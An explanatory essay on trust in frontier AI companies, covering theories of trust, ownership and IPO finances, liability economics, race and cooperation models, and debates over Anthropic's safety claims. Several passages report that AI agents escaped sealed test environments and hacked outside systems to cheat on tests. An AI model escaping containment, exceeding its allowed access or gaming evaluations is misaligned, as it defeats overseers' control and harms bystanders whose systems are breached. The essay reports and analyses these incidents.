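# Trust in AI companies: profit incentives, safety disclosure and outside verification

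## What trust means here, and how the companies are built

Frontier AI companies are those that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are the best known. Before such a company releases a new model, its staff usually test it for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems, decide whether the remaining danger is acceptable, and publish their reasons. The company also earns money from the release, and hardly anyone outside it can repeat the tests or see the evidence it didn't publish. What grounds, then, does an outsider have for believing a company that says its model is safe enough to release?

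In September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory) and SpaceX (Elon Musk's rocket company, which also develops AI) publicly agreed that the industry should slow down to leave time for safety work. Critics objected within days, and Bradley Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, attributed much of the objection to distrust of the companies making the proposal. A month earlier Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had written a post blaming the public's negative view of AI on "fundamentally a crisis of trust", as Jason Ma (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*.

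### Trust and reliance

Philosophers distinguish trust from mere reliance. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Annette Baier describes a local shop where someone has deliberately poisoned food on the shelves. Shoppers may have no choice but to keep buying there. They can rely on security guards to scare off poisoners, and on the shopkeeper to take precautions to protect his profits, even if he cares nothing for his customers. Trust, for Baier, means depending on another person's good will. Only someone who trusts can be betrayed. Immanuel Kant's neighbours, for example, merely relied on his regular habits as a clock, so if he had slept in one day he would have disappointed them without betraying them.

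In Baier's example, shoppers may trust the shopkeeper to want them unharmed, at least as long as he can act on that want without giving up profit. This condition fits AI companies closely. When good will and profit would lead a company to take the same precautions, an outsider cannot tell which one is motivating it. The technology investor Gavin Baker made roughly this point about Amodei's September proposals for regulating AI. Olson reports that Baker called Amodei surely sincere and added that the moves "would be good for his business over the long-term". Both can be true, but an outsider cannot tell from the proposals alone which motive Amodei would follow if the two conflicted.

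The political theorist Russell Hardin argues in *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002) that trust rests on the trusted person's self-interest. On his account, I trust you because I think you want our relationship to continue and therefore have your own reasons to take my interests into account: "you encapsulate my interests in your own interests." A bank that pays for an AI model every month gives the company selling it such a reason, since the bank can leave if the model leaks its data. Someone who has never bought anything from the company has no relationship with it for the company to preserve, even if they would suffer if a criminal used its model to attack a hospital. Encapsulated interest therefore gives customers better grounds for trust than it gives bystanders, unless courts, regulators or the press penalize the company when bystanders are harmed.

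Both accounts have critics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* tests Hardin's account with an employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he wants them around so he can daydream about having sex with them. Hardin's account would count him as trustworthy, because he values the relationship and serves many of the women's interests. The women would disagree if they knew his reason, and the encyclopedia concludes that Hardin has described only reliability. Baier's critics point out that people trust strangers without presuming any good will, and that a confidence trickster depends on his victim's good will without trusting the victim. Both accounts are also harder to apply to companies, because most of this literature models trust on relations between two people. A company's employees may care a great deal about the public, but they can leave, and its board can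 change.

An outsider can weigh a company's safety claim without settling what "trust" means, but it helps to know that self-interest and good will fail in different circumstances. Self-interest protects the public only while harm would cost the company more than caution does. Good will can last through a quarter of poor results, but it doesn't help once the people who have it are overruled inside the company.

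In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that a sensible person wants to trust the trustworthy and refuse the rest, and so has to judge trustworthiness. She thinks people who worry about trust usually just want more of it, which she calls "a stupid aim". The investors who handed their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff had plenty of trust. A company cannot rebuild trust by its own efforts, because other people give it. The company can only be trustworthy and supply evidence that they can use. O'Neill's example is a shop that takes back socks with no questions asked. This makes the shop vulnerable to the customer, which she regards as very good evidence.

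Evidence can also be strong enough to make trust unnecessary. O'Neill (2002) writes in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, "Where we have guarantees or proofs, we don't need to trust." She doubts that anyone has such certainty in public life. When auditors check the accounts, for example, someone still has to decide whether to believe the auditors.

### Competence, honesty and commitment

O'Neill breaks trustworthiness into competence, honesty and reliability. For an AI company, reliability is best understood as commitment, which means that the company keeps doing what it said it would do even after this works against its interests.

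Trust in an AI company depends on its competence as well as its honesty and good intentions. In the summer of 2026, AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own, broke out of the sealed environments where companies were testing them and hacked outside systems to cheat on the tests. Vinh Nguyen, former chief AI officer of the US National Security Agency, describes this in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier's Future*. One incident, at OpenAI, involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. OpenAI's engineers may have acted in good faith, but they tried to contain an agent and failed, so even a sincere assurance from them that the container would hold would have been wrong.

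Honesty concerns whether a company tells others what it believes. Anthropic's leaders warn in public that AI could destroy humanity, and Olson thinks they mean it. In October 2026 the company filed the registration statement that US law requires before a public sale of shares. According to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and treats the problem of making AI systems act as intended as mostly a prosaic one. He thought Anthropic was "downplaying the danger quite a lot". If he is right, investors and the public got different accounts of the same product. But this is one reader's view of the filing's emphasis, and it does not show that Anthropic said anything false. O'Neill reserves the word deception for misleading people on purpose. Anthropic's filing was also public, so anyone could compare it with the company's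 warnings. OpenAI submitted its paperwork confidentially in June, so the lack of a similar complaint about it does not show that OpenAI was more candid.

One example of commitment is Anthropic and OpenAI's September 2026 promise to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. The companies also agreed to let evaluators publish their findings without company editorial control, apart from limited removal of sensitive or legally privileged material. This exposes the companies to scrutiny from the people they want to convince. But the promise is weak evidence of what they would do if an evaluator's finding would delay a valuable product.

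These qualities call for different evidence, and a company may have one without the others. Accidents and test results help show how competent a company is. Judging honesty requires comparing what the company published with what it knew. Commitment mostly takes time to observe, unless breaking the promise carries a penalty. On how to resolve the crisis of trust, Amodei wrote that an advertisement claiming that AI will cure cancer would persuade nobody, and that "the thing that will work is actually curing cancer." A cure would be strong evidence of competence in medicine, but it would not help a stranger much in judging whether the company's next statement on the dangers of its models was accurate. Amodei also promised to speak honestly about risks in the meantime, which is closer to what a stranger needs, provided there is some way to check it.

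Trust also depends on the task. O'Neill would trust a particular schoolteacher to teach a class to read but not to drive the school minibus. Similarly, a hospital might reasonably trust an AI company to handle its records but not to decide alone how powerful a model to build next.

### What the company sees and the public does not

The company holds most of the evidence for all of these judgements. Its staff can see unreleased models, their training data, the tests that went badly, incident logs and colleagues' objections. The public sees what the company publishes and what journalists, former employees and outside testers find out. Nguyen, in the Council on Foreign Relations article, describes an information asymmetry that also disadvantages business customers, regulators and allied governments. The US government has done little to reduce it. The White House runs a voluntary process for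 evaluating the cyber risks of advanced AI but has refused to disclose much about it, and Nguyen writes that even the AI companies struggle to assess how rigorous the process is.

In daily life people manage gaps like this by dealing with each other repeatedly and noticing who lets them down. O'Neill explains in *What makes a Good Auditor?* that this does not work with large institutions because outsiders do not know the people, cannot see how the institution works and lack the expertise. Another obstacle, which she thinks goes very deep, is that untrustworthy people have to hide that they are untrustworthy, because a dishonest claim fails at once if everyone can detect it. A careless or dishonest company will therefore try to publish something that looks like a careful company's report.

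The companies' main safety documents result from this situation. A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Outsiders can compare these promises with the company's later conduct. A system card is released with a model and describes the company's tests and their results. In a risk report, the company goes further and argues, with evidence, that its models pose a stated level of danger, such as very low.

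The company writes all of these documents and decides what goes into them, and it has commercial reasons both to disclose and to keep quiet. O'Neill warned in 2002 that people who know their words will become public may "massage the truth", and that large amounts of unsorted information can leave readers less certain. Readers can place trust well when they can trace a specific claim to a particular source and run some check on it. By that standard, one figure that an outsider can recompute is a better basis for trust than a hundred pages of test results that nobody outside the company can reproduce.

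### Who owns the companies and who pays for them

How a company would act under pressure depends partly on who it answers to and where its money comes from. Google, through its parent company Alphabet, and Meta are ordinary publicly traded companies. Both had large advertising businesses long before they built frontier models, so neither depends on selling AI to survive.

OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 as a nonprofit to build AI for everyone's benefit. In 2025 it made its business a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. The nonprofit kept formal control. Musk, a co-founder and early donor, sued to undo the change, and in May 2026 a judge dismissed the case after a jury found that he had filed it too late. The following month OpenAI filed confidential paperwork to sell shares to the public. Matt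 O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, put the company's value at $852 billion and reported that it was spending more than it made. He quoted the analyst Nate Elliott, who saw few other places for OpenAI to find "the enormous capital required to support its costs".

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, and its stated mission is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. It filed its *Form S-1* (2026), the registration statement that Mowshowitz read, on October 26. Its shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19, at an offer price of $83 that valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Alexei Oreskovic's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (2026). The public offering raised about $93.5 billion. Anthropic received $91.6 billion of that, and existing shareholders received the rest (Anthropic, 2026).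 In a private sale alongside the offering, seven companies bought another $26 billion of shares. They were Google, which is a direct competitor, Microsoft, and five companies in the chip business (AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Nvidia and an arm of the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC), which gains when AI companies buy more computing power.

Anthropic's founders will largely keep running the company through a special class of share. Mowshowitz reads the October filing as showing that the company took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026. The filing also showed a loss of about $80 billion, which he attributes to accounting, because the company had to revalue notes it owed to investors as its share price rose. He puts its cash before the offering at $131 billion and its commitments to pay for computing power at roughly $800 billion. The commitments are more than three times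 the cash, even with the proceeds of both November sales added. The difference has to come from future customers or investors, and a long delay to a new model would make both harder to find.

### What polls of trust measure

Nguyen wrote in September 2026 that public mistrust of AI had reached an all-time high. Such findings describe how people feel about an industry, and O'Neill warns against treating them as evidence of how any one company behaves. She cites a 2007 Ipsos MORI poll in Britain in which 90% of respondents said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth and 18% said the same of journalists. The 90% figure doesn't help a patient choose a surgeon, though. She suggests that most people, if asked whether they trust greengrocers, would sensibly reply "To do what?" A question about trust in "AI companies" likewise covers firms with different records and very different tasks.

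What people do can be better evidence of trust than what they tell a pollster, but only where they have a choice. O'Neill observes that people who seriously mistrust tap water boil it or buy bottled water, so those who keep drinking it probably trust it more than they admit. Likewise, chatbot subscribers can cancel, so staying is some evidence that they trust the product for the jobs they give it. Their behavior doesn't show whether they trust AI companies with the larger dangers, because they can't opt out of those. If an agent escapes from a test and breaks into a bank, a person who has never used an AI model is as exposed as any subscriber.

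## The case that profit will override safety

Economists call harm to bystanders an externality, a cost that falls on someone outside the transaction. A company deciding whether to take a precaution compares the precaution's price with what the company itself would lose in an accident. If the accident is large enough, the company's loss is far smaller than the total loss to everyone.

This argument does not depend on executives being greedy or dishonest. The Financial Times column *AI companies are just companies* accepts that Amodei is sincere about steering AI away from bad outcomes, but calls his words "just noise" for predicting how a conflict between profit and safety will end. Investors who expect high returns fund frontier AI, and OpenAI raised $122 billion in a single round. The columnist expects investors to sack Amodei or OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, if either balances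 safety against growth in a way that displeases them. The column credits profit with serving the common good in most cases, but argues that companies pay for harm to outsiders only when something forces them to.

The prediction about sackings is too strong for Anthropic, whose founders are hard to remove. But Anthropic still depends on customers and investors to pay for its computing power, so its executives can face pressure to put profit first even if they are unlikely to be fired.

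### When a worthwhile test loses money

Suppose a company has a model ready for release. Another month of testing would cost it $1 billion and cut the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by one percentage point. One percent of $1 trillion is $10 billion, so the test is worth ten times its cost to society. But if the company is worth $50 billion, its owners can lose only that much, even if a court orders it to pay the full $1 trillion. To them the test is worth one percent of $50 billion, or $0.5 billion. That is half what it costs, so they skip it.

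In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the legal economist Steven Shavell analyzes the general case of a party that is "judgment proof", meaning it cannot pay all the damages it owes. Let x be the cost of the care a company takes, p(x) the probability of an accident, which falls as x rises, and L the harm. Society is best off with the x that minimizes x + p(x)L. A company that must pay for any harm it causes, but has assets y smaller than L, roughly minimizes x + p(x)y. It has less to lose, so it spends less on care, and if y is small enough it takes no care at all.

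Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that plans to build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses. The utility may build the plant when it shouldn't, and then spend too little on running it safely. An AI company could likewise build a model against society's interests, and then test it too little.

A company worth $2 trillion could pay for the whole disaster. The month of testing would cost it $1 billion and reduce its expected losses by $10 billion, so it would run the test. Testing breaks even for a company worth $100 billion, and investors valued Anthropic at fifteen times that in November 2026. Much of that value is hoped-for profit that victims could never collect, but the owners would still lose it. By this arithmetic, the largest AI companies have a better reason to be careful than a start-up does.

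The problem returns when the harm far exceeds the company's value. If a disaster did $100 trillion of harm, cutting its chance by one percentage point would be worth $1 trillion to society but only $20 billion to the $2 trillion company. The company would still pay for the $1 billion month of testing, but it would refuse an equally effective precaution that cost $30 billion. If AI killed everyone, as some of Anthropic's staff fear it could, no court would be left to award damages. The executives would have a personal reason to be careful, since they would die too, but their lives would be a tiny part of the loss.

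Liability also fails when nobody can show who caused the harm. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, lists the chance that an injurer never faces a lawsuit as a separate limit on what liability can do. Suppose the $2 trillion company thinks there is only a 5% chance that a court would trace the $1 trillion disaster to its model. The test is then worth only $0.5 billion to the company (5% of $10 billion), so it skips the test, as the small company did.

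It is unclear how often AI harms will be untraceable. *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other groups filed against five AI companies, alleges that OpenAI took days to discover that hundreds of its agents had escaped and hacked an outside platform in July. If the company's own engineers took that long, a victim without access to its logs would presumably have had more trouble identifying the source. But the complaint also attributes other incidents to particular AI models, including an intrusion into an Australian government health database, so investigators can trace some of these attacks.

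A company's incentive to test also depends on the liability rule. The examples so far assume strict liability, under which a company pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it failed to take proper care. Suppose the extra month of testing would cut the chance of disaster from 3% to 2%, and courts would regard skipping it as negligent. If the $50 billion company skips the test, it risks 3% of its value, or $1.5 billion. Running the test costs $1 billion and removes that whole liability, so the company runs it. This works only if a court knows what proper care is, and for a new kind of model, the best-informed witnesses mostly work for the company.

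Compulsory insurance has a similar weakness. Shavell finds that a fully insured company has no financial reason to take any care if insurers can't observe how careful it is and set premiums accordingly. If they can, compulsory insurance leads companies to take the right amount of care.

### Why competitors cut corners together

In these examples, the company escapes most of the harm from a disaster. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows that competition can make developers reckless even when they would suffer the full harm themselves.

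"Racing to the Precipice" models a race between n teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins, so taking precautions makes a team less likely to win. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. When e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

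Armstrong and his co-authors look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own. They first assume that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If every team chooses the same s, each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth se more than letting a rival win, so the expected gain is εse/μ. Lowering safety also adds ε to the risk of disaster if the team wins, for an expected loss of ε/n. The gain and loss are equal at s = μ/(en). If that number is above 1, the equilibrium is complete safety.

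Extra teams make this worse because a team's own recklessness harms it only if it wins. With more rivals, it wins less often, so the expected harm from skimping on safety falls while the gain stays the same.

Now suppose every team knows the others' capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. To catch up, the second team must set its safety Δ lower than the leader's level, s. It would then succeed with probability s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e), where e is the level of enmity. The two are equal when s = Δ/e, and if the leader were any safer than that, the second team would undercut it. At maximum enmity (e = 1), a leader who is ahead by 0.1 can set its safety no higher than 0.1 without being undercut, which means a 90% chance of disaster.

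There is also an intermediate case, in which each team knows only its own capability and the weaker teams cut the most corners. With μ at 2 and e at 1, the formulas in the paper give these probabilities of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

There are exceptions to both patterns. If teams know only their own capability and differences in capability matter a lot, adding teams can reduce the danger, because the weak teams that take risks are less likely to win. With enmity at 0.5 and μ at 5, the risk is 3% for two teams and about 1% for five. When enmity and μ are both low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capabilities than only their own.

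The result depends heavily on how much speed a team gains by skimping on safety. When μ is close to zero, the only equilibrium is to take no precautions. The result also depends on enmity, since teams with no enmity (e = 0) have no reason to skimp. In the model, the winner gets everything and there are no customers, courts or binding agreements. Real AI companies sell competing products at the same time, and an unsafe one may lose buyers. The percentages are therefore not a forecast for the AI industry, but the mechanism behind them is plausible wherever being first is very valuable. The danger from information also concerns knowledge of rivals' capabilities, so it isn't a reason to stop outsiders from inspecting a company's precautions. Inspection might even help companies keep an agreement to slow down.

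Good intentions can even strengthen the incentive to race. The model assumes that all teams hold the same beliefs about safety, but a team that thinks its own AI would be safe with probability 0.9 and its rival's with probability 0.5 has a reason to win even if its enmity is zero. Anthropic has given a similar reason for not promising to pause alone. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical commentary on its safety framework, quotes the company as saying that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections. The commentary interprets the framework as committing Anthropic to safety only when it is in the lead. Similarly, the leader in the model takes more precautions as its lead grows. Anthropic may be right about its rivals, but each rival can also believe that its own AI would be safer than the others'.

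### People who have acted on this view

Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley served on OpenAI's nonprofit board, which had formal power to put the company's mission ahead of profit. The board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but he returned within days, and Toner and McCauley then left the board. In *The Economist* in May 2024, they concluded that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives" and asked governments to regulate. However, the board's stated complaint was that Altman had not been candid with it. The episode is good evidence that the board could not enforce its decision, but weaker evidence that profit overrode a particular safety measure.

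Jacob Coxon spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic. When he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", as Newton (2026) reports in *The AI safety vibe shift*. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI act as intended, publicly agreed with him about the danger. He put the chance at more than 10% that AI kills everyone within a decade, and said Anthropic had no plan yet for controlling superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, though he believed the company was trying its best. Both men could be right, because everyone in the race model is also trying their best.

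Anthropic answered that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. That claim compares Anthropic with companies under the same pressure, so it could be true even if its safeguards are inadequate. In October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, urged safety-minded staff at all the frontier companies to leave. If he is right that they can do more good outside these companies, employees' sincerity is a poor reason to trust a company.

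The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement* in November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. Its more than one thousand signatories say that Anthropic warns about AI that improves itself "yet races to build it first", and uses "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public while it weakens its pledges. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’* the Center's related charge that Anthropic presents self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage.

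The signatories include safety researchers, open-source advocates and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. People with such different aims probably don't share one theory of what is wrong with Anthropic. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, said they share a fear of "a company that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". Such a belief could be sincere, and it could drive a company to race even without profit. The statement also says that Anthropic's rivals are racing. It singles out Anthropic because the company presents itself as the safe one, so it is not evidence that OpenAI, Google or Meta behaves better.

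### The suspicion that warnings are good for business

David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, distrusts Anthropic for a different reason. He thinks its warnings serve its profits, and he calls this "regulatory capture". According to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), the charge is that Anthropic uses fear of AI to persuade the government to pass strict rules that only Anthropic can easily meet, which would eliminate start-ups and open-source models as competitors. Olson reports that Sacks and the venture capitalist Bill Gurley have also argued that a slowdown brokered by the leading companies could preserve their lead.

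Costly rules can have this effect. If complying with a law cost $100 million a year, a company with $50 billion in sales would spend 0.2% of its sales on it, while a start-up with $50 million in sales would owe twice its sales and have to close. Talking about safety can also attract customers directly. In the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, the institute's chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, says Anthropic marketed itself with a "veneer of safety". She thinks it worried too much about future catastrophes and too little about harm from existing chatbots.

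But warnings are also bad for business. Gavin Baker, the investor who thought Amodei's proposals would help Anthropic in the long term, has criticized him for feeding the public's dislike of AI, which has contributed to opposition to new data centers. Anthropic told investors that its stance on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*. That is only modest evidence that the warnings hurt its business, because companies list many possible troubles in such filings to protect themselves from lawsuits. The timing of the warnings is more telling. Newton, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, points out that Hubinger was saying in 2022, before Anthropic's model Claude existed, that AI might murder people, so Hubinger, at least,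 did not invent his fears to sell it. But the company can employ people with sincere fears and still use those fears to its advantage.

Someone can hold both suspicions about the companies' motives, because a company seeking profit could skimp on its own tests while lobbying for rules that hurt its rivals more. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic both of racing and of lobbying for "self-serving regulation". The suspicions conflict only over how dangerous AI is. A skipped test matters a great deal if there is a real chance of a huge disaster, and hardly at all otherwise. The charge that companies lobby for rules that benefit themselves is most damaging if they exaggerate the danger, but it could be true even if they don't, because an accurate warning can also be profitable.

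Lobbying could help show whether a company wants to avoid the cost of safety or to capture regulation. In the first case it should oppose any rule that slows it down, and in the second it should support rules that its rivals find harder to meet. Anthropic's record doesn't fit either pattern neatly. The Center for AI Safety says the company lobbied to weaken safety bills, while Sacks says it wants strict ones. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the company's own leaked draft bill stronger than an existing proposal in some ways and weaker in others. He thought it was not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. He also credits Anthropic with doing good things that substantially disadvantaged it. The most useful evidence would be support for rules that burden Anthropic more than its competitors.

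If the race model is right, the same policy could make the world safer and also entrench the leading companies. In that model, having fewer teams usually lowers the danger, and a longer lead lets the front-runner take more precautions. Sacks and Gurley object to a slowdown because it would protect the leaders from competition. Baker and the signatories of the November statement consider it dangerous in itself for a few companies to control a very powerful technology, and the model does not account for that danger. Someone who knew exactly why Amodei wanted a slowdown would still have to decide whether racing or concentrated control was the greater danger.

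## The case that the companies have reason to act responsibly

Armstrong and his co-authors left customers, courts and binding agreements out of their race model. People who expect AI companies to behave responsibly mostly start from those omissions. They argue that a company that wants to stay in business has its own reasons to be careful, even if its executives aren't unusually good people, and that OpenAI and Anthropic have given some power to people whose job is to put the mission first.

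### Customers, insurers and courts

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written while all three authors worked at OpenAI, applies the economics of product safety to AI. Buyers who know that a product is dangerous pay less for it or go elsewhere. Accidents damage a company's reputation, bring lawsuits and can provoke rules that burden the whole industry. A company that expects to face the same customers and regulators for years therefore has a financial reason to take care. Askell and her co-authors assume that companies care only about money in order to study the worst case, but they don't believe this is true, and they warn that treating companies as purely profit-driven can be self-fulfilling.

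Drug companies also gain by reaching the market first, yet they don't generally compete by cutting back on safety. Askell and colleagues thought the most likely explanation was that regulators, courts and buyers already penalize them for safety failures, but they judged these pressures weaker for AI. A hospital that buys an AI model, for example, can't inspect it for hidden faults. It could wait to see which models cause accidents, but that is a poor plan if the first accident might be a catastrophe.

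AI customers punish companies quickly for some things. Anthropic's revenue reached $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 45% in three months, but Mowshowitz considered this disappointing. He blamed a period when its models compared poorly with its rivals', and mentioned unpopular versions of its Opus model, a strong competitor from OpenAI and problems over data retention. Apart from data retention, these complaints were about how useful the models were.

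Customers may even turn away from companies whose models are cautious. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Associated Press, via ABC News, 2026), Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, points out that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models have become much warier of dangerous questions. She asks whether the companies will rethink those limits as they compete with Chinese open-source models that answer more freely.

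An insurer could check some of what customers can't, and charge careless companies more. It would need to see the company's precautions, the condition Shavell put on compulsory insurance. Askell and her co-authors add that the largest harms could exceed what any insurer can cover. Commercial pressure therefore works best on failures that a paying customer would notice, such as leaked records or a coding agent that deletes files.

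### Which payoffs make cooperation pay

A careful company may lose to careless rivals even if customers mildly prefer safety. Askell and her co-authors treat this as a collective action problem, in which every company would be better off if all were careful, but each gains by being less careful. They model it as a simple game between two companies, where a company "cooperates" by keeping up an acceptable level of safety work and "defects" by falling below it. Cooperating companies still compete on everything else.

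Each company's payoff is a if both cooperate, b if it cooperates alone, c if it defects alone and d if both defect. Let p be the probability it gives to its rival cooperating. Cooperation pays when

pa + (1 − p)b > pc + (1 − p)d.

Suppose a company's payoff is 3 if both companies take care, 0 if only it does, 4 if only its rival does, and 1 if neither does. Both companies prefer mutual care to mutual carelessness. But if a company believes its rival will take care with probability p, its expected payoff is 3p from taking care and 3p + 1 from being careless. Carelessness is better by 1 whatever p is, so reassuring the company about its rival is not enough to make it take care.

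Askell and her co-authors list five things that make cooperation more attractive: a higher p, a higher a, a higher b, a lower c and a lower d. With the same illustrative numbers, some of these changes work out as follows:

| What changes | New payoffs | Cooperation pays when |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | None | Never |
| Customers leave a careless company for a careful rival | c falls to 2 | p is above 1/2 |
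| Customers do this, and being careful alone costs less | c falls to 2, b rises to 0.5 | p is above 1/3 |
| A law fines any careless company 2 | c falls to 2, d falls to −1 | Always |

Customers can only move to a careful company if there is one. Their pressure therefore makes carelessness less rewarding for a company whose rival is careful, but may make little difference when both are careless. Both can then stay careless because neither expects the other to change. Trust between companies matters in this situation. A company that shows its rivals what precautions it takes gives them more reason to expect it to be careful. If they take more care as a result, the company can then expect the same of them. Distrust can spread in the same way.

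A fine applies whatever the rival does. With these numbers, any fine above 1 makes care the better choice for both companies, provided someone can detect carelessness. The paper's examples of industry self-regulation support the need for detection. The US nuclear industry's own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, has a better reputation than the chemical industry's Responsible Care program. Askell and her co-authors suggest this may be because the nuclear body has an agreement with a government regulator that can monitor it and impose sanctions.

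The paper acknowledges that its game is crude. Real companies choose how much to spend on safety, may neglect it without meaning to, and often can't tell whether a rival has kept an agreement. Repeated dealings normally make cooperation easier, because a company that cheats can expect retaliation later. But the paper warns that very rapid progress could make AI development more like a game played once, and a close contest makes defecting more tempting. By that reasoning, the faster progress of 2026 gave the companies more reason to want cooperation but weakened their incentive to cooperate themselves.

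### Raising standards from the front

Amodei makes a more ambitious argument, which he calls the "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he rejects both building AI too fast and not building it, since abstaining would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian states. Anthropic's middle way is to build carefully, succeed commercially and get companies to compete on safety.

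*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) explains how one company could influence the rest. The company publishes safety methods that others can copy, and its analyses of risk help the public oversee the whole industry. It also competes for staff. Amodei writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of some responsible practice. He asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after hearing it from a few candidates. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. In the game, a company that loses good researchers by being careless has a lower c.

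Amodei's evidence is his own experience, and he has a stake in the conclusion. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) likes the mechanism and thinks its effects are usually good. But he worries that candidates may cite a practice mainly to show they would fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about how much recruits care about it.

Mowshowitz's larger objection is that Anthropic is running two races, one toward better safety practices and one toward superintelligence, and draws its rivals into both. Amodei concedes part of this, writing that a leading company can do more to raise other companies' safety standards but that being ahead also speeds up the field. He adds that a company that isn't in the lead can still raise standards, though less effectively. Mowshowitz takes that as a reason not to insist on leading.

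Amodei replies that the danger depends on how people build AI, and that the right choices can make it very small. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Mowshowitz thinks even the best current practices are "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence. Their main disagreement is over whether good practice can make the technology safe. If it can, spreading it may be worth some extra speed, but otherwise Anthropic's example mostly brings the danger closer.

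Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that the company sometimes does the right thing at a cost, but says that at other times it doesn't.

### What a request for binding rules shows

In the September essay, Amodei called for more than a good example. He had become convinced that safety work could not keep up, partly because AI was helping to build its successors and partly because OpenAI's agents had escaped that summer. He feared that a similar swarm of agents could take over the internet within six to twelve months. He proposed outside evaluators inside each company, then common safety standards and limits on speed among companies in democracies, and finally coordination with authoritarian governments. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

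Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that leaders of rival companies endorsed the call within nine hours. Musk wrote that "Dario is right", and Altman agreed on the need to pace the frontier. Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis called the direction correct but wanted to work through the details.

The endorsements can also be read less favorably. Members of Congress were demanding action 51 days before an election, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to outlaw the most advanced AI. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown with terms set by others. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom. But he notes that Anthropic was winning the race, and he questions whether the industry should regulate itself even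 if Amodei's concern is genuine.

David Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and wrote that if they didn't, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". The cooperation game shows why this test fails. With the original payoffs, a company gets 3 from mutual care, 1 from mutual carelessness and 0 if it is careful alone. A company that sincerely prefers mutual care will therefore ask for a rule that binds everyone and refuse to go first. A company that only wants to burden its rivals, or to head off a harsher law, would do the same. Asking for such a rule is evidence against the idea that a company wants complete freedom to be careless, but it does little to distinguish between the other motives.

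Another reason to involve the government is that, as Amodei notes, some forms of coordination are legally difficult for companies. Antitrust law exists partly to stop competitors from making deals at the public's expense, and an agreement to release products more slowly could look like such a deal.

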